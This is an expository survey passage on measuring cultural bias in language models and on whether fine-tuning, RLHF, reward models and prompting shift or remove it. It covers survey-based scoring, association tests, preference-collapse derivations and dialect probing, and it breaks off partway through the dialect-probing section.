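# Whether Fine-Tuning, RLHF and Multi-Model Correction Can Remove Cultural Bias from Language Models

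## What cultural bias in a language model is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most of the text they learn from is English, and it covers some parts of the world in far more detail than others, so the models tend to answer from the standpoint of some cultures and to get others wrong. Cultural bias is a systematic tendency to favour, assume or misrepresent the values, practices or people of particular cultures. Developers try to reduce it by training models further on chosen examples, by training them to give answers that people prefer, and by having models criticise and revise one another's work. How well these methods work depends a good deal on which bias is being considered and how it is measured.

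Explicit bias appears in a model's answers when someone asks openly about a group, while implicit bias appears in its associations, defaults or viewpoint when the task does not look like a test of bias. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) found both in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They gave it short scenes about two people and asked questions that the scenes did not settle, so the right answer was "unknown". The model showed explicit bias when a scene named the two people's castes (hereditary ranks, chiefly in India). Its answers still leaned towards the stereotype, scoring 0.48 on a scale from 0 (no lean) to 1 (the stereotyped answer every time). It showed implicit bias about Muslims. It declined to answer when the prompt named a Muslim, or a man called Mohammed, but gave the stereotyped answer when the prompt described "a person who prays five times a day".

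### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers run the model over a corpus of web pages, books and other text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, and it describes weddings or families in whatever way the corpus makes likely. Filtering the corpus also affects these descriptions. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites C4, a web corpus whose makers filtered out harmful content and in doing so also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

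Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on a much smaller set of example prompts with good answers written by people or other models. This turns a base model into one that replies to questions, and the examples also teach it how direct and formal to be and what to assume. Changing every weight takes a lot of computation, so many experiments on cultural bias use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA replaces a large matrix W with W + BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

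In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference r(A) − r(B) predicts how often people pick A over B. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method separates the quality of an answer from its familiarity to the raters, so the raters' own culture can influence what the model learns. Some developers publish a copy of the model after every training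 stage, which lets outsiders look for the stage where a bias enters. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) follows one such series of copies from the Llama 3.1 70B base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### What it would mean to remove the bias

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to serve at a wedding. A developer could want at least three different things from an unbiased answer.

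One task is matching, in which the user names a population and the answer should agree with what those people do or think. An answer can include local details and still get a custom wrong. *TALES* (2025), a study of cultural errors in stories that models write, records a story in which a wedding of the Meitei, who live mainly in Manipur in north-east India, opens with the grand feast. Such weddings usually end with it. Naming a country may also be too broad, since customs can vary within it. *Common to Whom?* (2026) covers customs region by region within India, with questions about the colour of the bride's outfit, the main spice in local dishes and the food ceremonies at festivals.

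Neutrality, a different aim, applies when the user doesn't specify a culture. The model should not assume a tiered white cake and a champagne toast. It could ask where the wedding is or offer a range of options. Finally, even treatment is about differences between groups. For example, a couple in Lagos should not get a shorter or cheaper menu than a couple in Lyon.

If the user adds that the couple are Muslim, a model that aims at matching will leave wine and pork off the wedding menu. That model would fail a strict test of even treatment, which swaps one group's name for another and counts any change in the answer as bias. It could pass by giving everyone the same menu, but that menu would be wrong for most of them. Neutrality also conflicts with matching. If the user writes in Japanese and mentions no country, a guess that the wedding is in Japan will usually be right, but it is still a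 default. Even treatment can improve without benefiting anyone, if the model only gets worse for the people it used to serve best.

Murray-Rust and colleagues doubt that "bias" is the right word for most of this. They argue that bias is a deviation from a standard. A system that decides on loans or job applications can be judged against an outside standard, such as a law or a protected attribute. A model that writes a story or gives advice makes no decision that anyone could audit, and there is no counterfactual output to compare with the one it gave, so calling it "biased" leaves unsaid what it is biased relative to. They propose the term "positionality" instead, because a model's output always reflects a position, which builds up in layers from the corpus and the fine-tuning to the product's hidden instructions and the conversation itself. In their view, developers take a position when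 they train a model and ought to state it and answer for it, but at present they tend to talk of removing a defect.

The argument weakens neutrality most, because any list of wedding menu suggestions favours somebody, whether it weights countries equally, by population or by their share of the chatbot's users. It weakens matching and even treatment less, because matching can be judged against a survey of the named population, and even treatment against a principle of non-discrimination. Researchers still have to choose which population to match and which groups to compare, and many leave the choice unstated. Ghosh and Wilson, in a review cited by Murray-Rust and colleagues, found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the term.

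### Survey answers and the distance between them

Most tests of matching take their human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of values that began in 1981. For its seventh wave, between 2017 and 2022, interviewers asked about 94,000 people in 64 countries and territories the same 290 questions, on subjects from religion and family to trust and the economy. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) turned the results into more than 20 million test items in *WORLDVALUESBENCH*. Each item gives facts about a respondent, such as country, education level and whether the person lives in a town, followed by a question that the model has to answer with a rating.

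Researchers usually put such a question to a model through a persona, an identity that the prompt describes and tells the model to adopt when answering. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, build personas from country, sex, age group and education. In an experiment on whether fine-tuning can correct the answers, they ask each persona "How important is God in your life?" 100 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. They can then compare the spread of answers with the spread among real people of that description.

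To compare the two spreads they use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth laid out along the scale, the distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other: the amount moved times how far it goes. On a scale from 1 to 10 this comes to a simple sum,

$$\hat{W}_1 = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} \left| F_{\text{human}}(k) - F_{\text{model}}(k) \right|$$

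where F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. Dividing by 9, the largest possible value, puts the result between 0 (identical) and 1 (everyone at opposite ends). Many papers report an alignment score instead, which in its common form is 1 minus this distance, averaged over questions.

In a made-up population, 20% of people answer 1, 30% answer 5 and 50% answer 10, while a model always answers 5. From k = 1 to k = 4, the share of answers at or below k is 0.2 for the people and 0 for the model, a gap of 0.2 at each of four values. From k = 5 to k = 9, the shares are 0.5 and 1, a gap of 0.5 at each of five values. The gaps add up to 0.8 + 2.5 = 3.3, and dividing by 9 gives a distance of 0.37. Czolgowski and Iyasele report a similar distance, 0.365, for American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Of the real men, 37% answered 10, while Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered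 5 nine times in ten.

Zhao and colleagues explain why a measure must take the order of the answer scale into account. If every person answers 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, a model that always answers 2 is nearly right, and a model that always answers 10 is as wrong as possible. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is the same for both models.

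The Wasserstein distance has limitations too. It shows that a model has missed the spread of opinion, but not whether the model's answers are too moderate or too extreme. In the made-up population, where the human average is 6.7, a model that always answered 7 would score 0.37, and so would a model that always answered 10. Tests that count exact matches have a worse problem, because they reward a model for ignoring the respondent. On Ziaei's set of WVS questions, always giving each question's most common answer is right 52.6% of the time, matching GPT-4o.

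Small samples also make the measured distance less precise. Some of Czolgowski and Iyasele's personas are based on only about ten real respondents, and for these the 95% confidence interval around the distance is roughly 0.30 wide, compared with under 0.05 for personas with more than 300 respondents.

### Association tests and open-ended writing

Implicit bias needs indirect tests, which *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, sorts into tests of word association, generated text and decisions. The word association tests derive from psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the score comes from the difference in reaction time between pairings that fit a stereotype and pairings that go against it.

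Because a chatbot has no comparable reaction time, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, give the model a list of words and ask it to write one of two group labels beside each. They calculate the share of words under each label that fits the stereotype, add the two shares and subtract 1, so that 0 means no association and 1 a complete one. Given fourteen school subjects and the labels "boy" and "girl", GPT-4 put "girl" beside seven, five of them arts or humanities, and "boy" beside the other seven, five of them sciences, engineering or mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Given sixteen pleasant and unpleasant words and the labels "black" and "white", it put "white" beside every pleasant word and "black" beside every unpleasant one, for a score of 1.

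Bai and colleagues add a decision test on the same themes. The model writes profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the stereotypes come from American research on race and gender, so the results apply only loosely to culture in the wider sense.

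ImplicitBBQ covers more kinds of groups, since a cue such as prayer or dress can signal religion, region or caste. Vedula and colleagues started with 140 candidate cues and kept the 60 on which human annotators substantially agreed. Across eight open-weight models (which anyone can download), the average bias score on questions whose answer the text didn't settle rose from 0.05 when the text named the group to 0.31 when it only gave cues. For caste, the score with cues was 0.60. Three closed models scored much lower on a smaller sample of questions, with 0.10 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.09 for GPT-5-mini and 0.03 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

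People mostly use chatbots to write and to get advice, so some researchers test for bias in those uses directly. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. In one task the model had to choose a gendered word to complete a sentence, and in the others it wrote a story or a news item. Their stereotype score is the probability that the model gives an occupation its stereotyped gender, minus the probability that it gives the opposite one. In English the score was between 0.5 and 0.8 for sentences, between 0.1 and 0.4 for stories and near 0 for news. In Chinese it was between 0.2 and 0.7, and the tasks' ranges overlapped considerably. A forced choice can therefore overstate the bias in ordinary writing, while a question that allows a refusal can understate it.

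Cultural bias is also hard to measure in open-ended writing, because a story full of Chinese names looks Chinese whatever happens in it. Feng and colleagues extracted cultural details from the stories and news items, translated them into English and then masked the names. Translation and masking each made a classifier much worse at identifying which language a detail had come from, so part of what looked like cultural grounding was names and wording. Open-ended writing also has to be scored, often by a judge model, and judge models do not always agree.

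*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) combines the two approaches by scoring 840 replies from three leading models against WVS data. The models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas for people in ten countries. Their advice leaned towards individualism by 0.76 points on average, and by 1.85 for Nigeria. The lean was larger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed in those about authority at work. Japan was the only country where the advice leaned the other way (−0.43), fitting an old stereotype of the country better than the values its people now report.

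### Naming the country in the prompt

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison that most later work builds on. It compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national survey data for 107 countries and territories from the WVS and its European counterpart. The comparison used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, on which political scientists place countries by their values. The questions include happiness, trust, authority, God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, compresses the ten answers into two coordinates. One runs from survival values to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality, and the other from traditional to secular values. Each country is a point on the map, and each model is placed on the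 same map by its answers to the ten questions as "an average human being". The paper measures bias as the straight-line distance between a model's point and a country's point.

When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues then tried a simple remedy called cultural prompting, in which they told the model that it was a person born and living in a given country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought the answers closer to the survey for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

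In the remaining 19 to 29% of countries, cultural prompting either didn't improve the match or made it worse. Jordan's distance from GPT-4o fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finland's, and asking it to answer as a Finn moved them further away. Cultural prompting therefore improves the match for most countries and worsens it for some, but it doesn't make the model more neutral, because the default answers stay the same.

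The map's two coordinates capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a short distance on it can hide large disagreements. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the same Western clustering even in three Chinese-developed Qwen2.5 models, and AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, did not move towards Arab values. The paper concludes that the pattern may come less from the models' training data than from the test, which was ten questions in English. Some tilt does appear without that test. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, prompts in seven languages produced advice that leaned the same way in most of the ten countries studied.

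Asking in the local language doesn't bring a model much closer to local opinion either. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. The models' English answers were about 0.31 to 0.37 from the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching language alone barely changed that distance, and slightly increased it for three of the four models. Telling GPT-5.4 to answer as a person from the country reduced the distance by 0.03. Asking it to predict what such a person would answer reduced it by 0.07, about a fifth. Prediction worked better than role-play for every model except Claude, where the two tied, so a persona test can understate what a model has learned about a country. The gains came mostly on questions about religion, gender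 roles and work, and were much smaller on trust in institutions or democracy.

A better prompt can reduce cultural bias further. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the map test on five open-weight models, then used software to write the prompt. The software proposes wordings, runs the model on a set of training countries, measures the distance on the map and keeps the wordings that shrink it. The scores below for optimised prompts are for countries outside the training set and come from the best of the study's four set-ups.

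| Model | Study | No country named | Country named by hand | Optimised prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Tao and colleagues | 2.69 | 1.65 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | Tao and colleagues | 2.71 | 1.77 | – |
| GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | 2.42 | 1.57 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eren and colleagues | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | Eren and colleagues | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Eren and colleagues | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
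| GPT-OSS 20B | Eren and colleagues | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Eren and colleagues | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Optimised prompts beat the hand-written line, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name, for four of the five models, but did worse for Llama 3.3. The results depended heavily on which model proposed the wordings, and when a very small one did, the optimised prompts for Gemma 3 did worse than the hand-written line. The gains were also uneven across countries. For GPT-OSS 120B, the distance to Jordan shrank by 4.29 and the distance to the United States by only 0.14, largely because the model's default was already close to the American position. The software was scored on the same distance it was minimising, using ten multiple-choice questions in English, and Eren and colleagues did not test whether the prompts improve longer writing. Neither kind of prompt changes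 the model's weights, so the default returns whenever a user does not name a country.

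## How ordinary fine-tuning and RLHF shift a model towards some cultures

The default answers that prompting doesn't change come partly from pretraining and partly from post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. Post-training data reflects the opinions and habits of whoever writes the examples and ranks the answers, though few developers set out to give a model a culture. They want it to follow instructions, write clearly and refuse dangerous requests.

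### Who writes the examples and ranks the answers

The raters whose preferences OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI published who its raters were. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that most developers who have since released human-written preference data have not done so.

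The rater is often a language model rather than a person. Ryan and colleagues studied four chat models built on two small base models, and GPT-4 had ranked the answers used to train three of them.

| Chat model | Base model | Version after SFT | Preference training | Who ranked the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | not released | reward model | people |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | DPO | GPT-4 |
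| Starling LM | Mistral v0.1 | OpenChat 3.5 | reward model | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr Beta | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral SFT | DPO | GPT-4 |

Much of the example data for these models also came from chatbots. One large source, ShareGPT, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. A model trained on such data may pick up whatever leanings OpenAI's models had, even if its developer hired no raters.

### Nine models, stage by stage

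The table contains nine models of about 7 billion weights each, including the base models and the intermediate versions. Ryan and colleagues tested them on English dialects, other languages and opinions.

The dialect test used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian players in a guessing game, where one player gives hints about a secret word without using forbidden words. The researchers cut each transcript off before the correct guess and asked the model for the word. The base version of Llama 2 got it right about 5% of the time and base Mistral about 8%, and their accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between dialects. After post-training, the gap was up to 17.1 points.

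Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Between Mistral and Mistral SFT, accuracy rose by 29.3 points on American games, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. For OpenChat, the gains were 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points respectively. Preference training changed accuracy much less, although it gave Zephyr a further significant gain on American English.

The narrow initial gap is weak evidence that the base models treated the dialects evenly, because a model that fails more than nine times in ten has little room to show a difference. SFT also left no group worse off, and a Nigerian player would have had far better results with OpenChat than with Mistral. But the models treated the dialects less evenly after SFT, because it helped Americans most.

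Post-training aimed at English also improved models' performance in many other languages. Ryan and colleagues used two tests in nine languages, including Arabic, Korean and Swahili. Scores on multiple-choice reading comprehension rose in most languages and never fell significantly. On the other test, which required finding the answer to a question in a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. The training data explain much of the difference. Tülu's developers meant to train on English, yet 13.1% of its SFT examples were in other languages, mostly because ShareGPT contained them. Zephyr's SFT data were 99.9% English. Every chat model's Bengali score fell on the passage test, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. Only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million SFT examples were in Bengali, and none of Zephyr's were.

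To study opinions, Ryan and colleagues took 245 questions from international surveys of people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it, to measure how much closer the model was to American opinion than to opinion in each other country. From Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat, this gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. Llama 2 had been 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States, but Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to the United States. All the other models made the same switch. The gaps for Germany, Australia and Brazil hardly changed.

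These shifts are small, and a growing gap between a model's agreement with American opinion and its agreement with Nigerian opinion doesn't prove that it moved away from Nigerian opinion. It could have moved closer to both, but more so to American opinion. Ryan and colleagues also used models that others had released, so they could not change one part of the training while keeping the rest the same.

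### SFT in newer models

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) changed one factor at a time. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, pausing at intervals to ask the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They drew the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o classed each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

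Two popular SFT datasets moved the same Llama model in different directions. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts matched the content of the datasets. Among the examples that touched on the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The datasets' compilers wanted to teach instruction-following and weren't trying to promote a view on immigration.

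Preference training on two standard datasets then moved the answers less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so the pairs carried little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues call the remaining drift minimal, which seems to understate it. On climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO, the algorithm behind much RLHF, and by 27 points under SimPO, a relative of DPO. When they built pairs that differed in stance, DPO strongly reinforced a stance that the SFT model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards a stance it did not favour. PPO hardly moved it in either direction.

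SFT seems to matter as much in far larger models. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the resulting models behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. Those tests did not cover culture, and the researchers warn that the finding may not hold for other model families.

The closest recent parallel to the 2024 study is Ziaei's work, which followed a series of 70-billion-parameter models. Ziaei measured how much a model's answers vary among personas from one country and divided that by the variation among real respondents, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal.

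| Stage | Five rich Western countries | Seven other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| after SFT | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| after DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap between the two groups of countries appeared at SFT and persisted. Accuracy at predicting individual answers rose by only 0.9 points at that stage. The base model's ratio was above 1, which means that its answers varied more than people's do. Some of that extra variation is probably noise, so the base model is an imperfect baseline. The test had only six questions. A smaller model of a different family, Qwen 3.5 9B, had almost no gap between the two groups, so the effect depends on the model as well as the method.

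Post-training can push a model towards individual choice or towards cultural norms, depending on the model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions to test whether they put a cultural norm or a person's own preference first. It finds that Llama moved a good deal towards personal preference and Qwen a little, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm.

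### What reward models learn

A reward model can have strong cultural preferences of its own. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling's reward model, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in each of 181 countries as the answer, and ranked the countries by the reward model's score. They reversed the order for unflattering questions. On average, the United States ranked above 99.4% of the other countries, and only Morocco ranked higher. Western Sahara and North Korea ranked lowest. For the 21 countries in two Gallup polls, the reward model's ranking correlated closely with that of American adults (0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll).

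Starling LM, the chatbot trained with this reward model, did not learn the same ranking. When Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability Starling LM assigned to the same sentences, the order barely correlated with the reward model's and closely matched those of other models built on Mistral. They think this is because a reward model only affects answers to the kinds of prompt used in training, which probably did not include questions about the best flag. Bias in a reward model is therefore a poor predictor of how the finished chatbot will respond to other kinds of prompt.

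Reward models other than Starling's also favour some groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models, including Starling's, with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how well they matched public opinion overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order and came closest to Southerners with less formal education. Prompts that asked for a particular group's view did not change this pattern. The comparison covers only Americans, so it can't confirm the ranking of countries.

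The language or dialect of a text also affects how reward models score it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human choices about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream white American English, and often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models built on Qwen scored most consistently in Chinese, while those built on Llama or Gemma scored most consistently in English.

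That last result suggests that a reward model has some of its bias before it is trained on preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest. Another, which the same developer had built on Llama with the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. Across 54 such prompts and ten reward models, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement and the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships.

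Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and that many did not close the gap between either model and Qwen. The study did not compare the scores for love and freedom with any country's values, but it does show that using a more varied set of raters would not, by itself, produce a reward model that reflects only the raters.

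### Why RLHF can erase a minority preference

Suppose that the raters do represent everybody and that the reward model learns their preferences exactly. RLHF can still shrink a minority's share of the answers. For a given prompt, it looks for the model π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The second term is the penalty for straying from the reference, and β sets its strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of penalty as the one most implementations use as of 2026.

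The probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the maximum a small increase in any answer's probability must be worth the same as in any other's. This makes r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the standard reward model sets the rewards so that $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ equals the raters' odds, 60/40 or 1.5. The trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are then the reference model's odds times $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model's odds are 1.5 to 1, which keeps the 60/40 split. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time even though 40% of raters preferred B.

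| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem, because the reference model rarely gives A and B equally often. If it gives A 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 6 to 1, or 86%. If it never gives B, the trained model never will either, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this extreme case preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. A small β amplifies the raters' majority preference, while a large β preserves what the model learned in SFT. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO also amplifies majorities.

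For culture, the effect is worst when the user names no country. The calculation applies to each prompt separately, so raters who disagree about what to serve at a wedding may well agree about what to serve at a Nigerian wedding. When the prompt doesn't name a country, the model can stop suggesting the smaller group's menu by default, even though it could still produce it on request.

The result describes where training would end if it reached the exact optimum, which real training may not do. Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta, by sampling pairs of answers. The reference models often assigned nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly divided. Some of that imbalance may come from answer length rather than opinion, because an answer's probability shrinks with every token,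 which tends to make a short answer far more probable than a long one.

### Preference-matching RLHF

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with −log π(y), which rewards the model for spreading its answers out. By the same derivation, the probability of an answer is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ and no longer depends on β or the reference model. If raters split 60/40 between two answers, the model gives those answers in the same proportion. They prove that this is the only penalty that always preserves the raters' split, apart from extra terms that don't change the optimum.

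But the reference model also kept the text readable. With about 50,000 possible tokens at each step, almost every possible answer is gibberish, and the new objective leaves some probability on all of it. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, was 2,344, against about 7 with standard RLHF. They therefore apply the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep the old kind of penalty for the rest. Among the likely answers, the model's probabilities still match the split in the raters' preferences.

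They tested this version on a public dataset of about 112,000 human comparisons, and measured how far each model's preference between two answers diverged from the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, or 29%, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, or 41%. The 41% figure overstates the method's benefit. It comes from runs with β at 0.1, where the researchers divided the reward by β before setting the target. With β at 1, the improvement for OPT-1.3B was about 24%. They argue that the rescaled reward may be closer to people's true preferences, but if the original reward was right, rescaling had already turned a 60/40 split into 98/2 in the target.

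The method also had drawbacks. In the best Llama run with β at 1, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer more than doubled in length. By the paper's own measure, the answers also became less varied, even though the method was designed to preserve variety. Xiao and colleagues did not test larger models or any cultural question. The method can only match the raters it has, so if they all come from one country, it will reproduce only that country's disagreements. This is one reason other researchers build reward models for several cultures.

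*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a less drastic change. The standard penalty keeps the model close to the reference and its answers varied, and the paper weights these two effects separately. With weight a on variety and b on closeness to the reference, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{b/a}\,e^{r(y)/a}$. Setting a to 1 avoids amplifying the raters' odds, and b can then be just large enough to keep the text fluent.

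### How much real training amplifies a majority

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured amplification directly, though only for groups within the United States. They took survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built eleven training sets in which one group's answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion weights with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the rest.

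All five routes amplified the majority on questions that the training data covered. The models leaned the same way on other questions, but less. The RLHF formula does not explain the whole pattern, because SFT alone, which uses no reward or penalty, was among the strongest amplifiers, and the two routes that ended with GRPO amplified least. Letting the models reason before answering brought the split close to that of the training data.

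Liu and colleagues also tried to undo a political leaning once a model had it. They started from eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set of opinions brought every version back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and the most lopsided versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach the middle. When the training included GRPO, no mixture of opinions worked for some versions. A developer who balances the preference data but not the SFT examples may therefore change the leaning very little.

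The leanings also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on answers to ordinary tasks from models that had these leanings. The tasks included no explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models took on the same preferences. Removing political or cultural questions from chatbot-written training data is therefore not enough to keep the chatbot's leanings out.

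## Why preference training can hide implicit bias without removing it

Preference training moves a model's survey answers towards American opinion, and it also changes how the model talks about groups of people. Developers' comparisons often include requests for insults or unfair judgements, with a refusal or polite correction as the preferred answer. A model trained on them will rarely agree that one race is lazier than another. But few of these comparisons teach it to treat two people alike when the prompt gives only an indirect sign of who they are, such as the dialect they write in.

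### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have used the matched-guise test since 1960 to study reactions to dialect. Listeners hear one message in two accents or languages and judge the character of each speaker. The message doesn't change, so a difference in the judgements points to the listeners' attitudes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models and called it matched-guise probing. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with Black Americans, and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that never mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded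 the probability of continuations such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

The association score for a trait x is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

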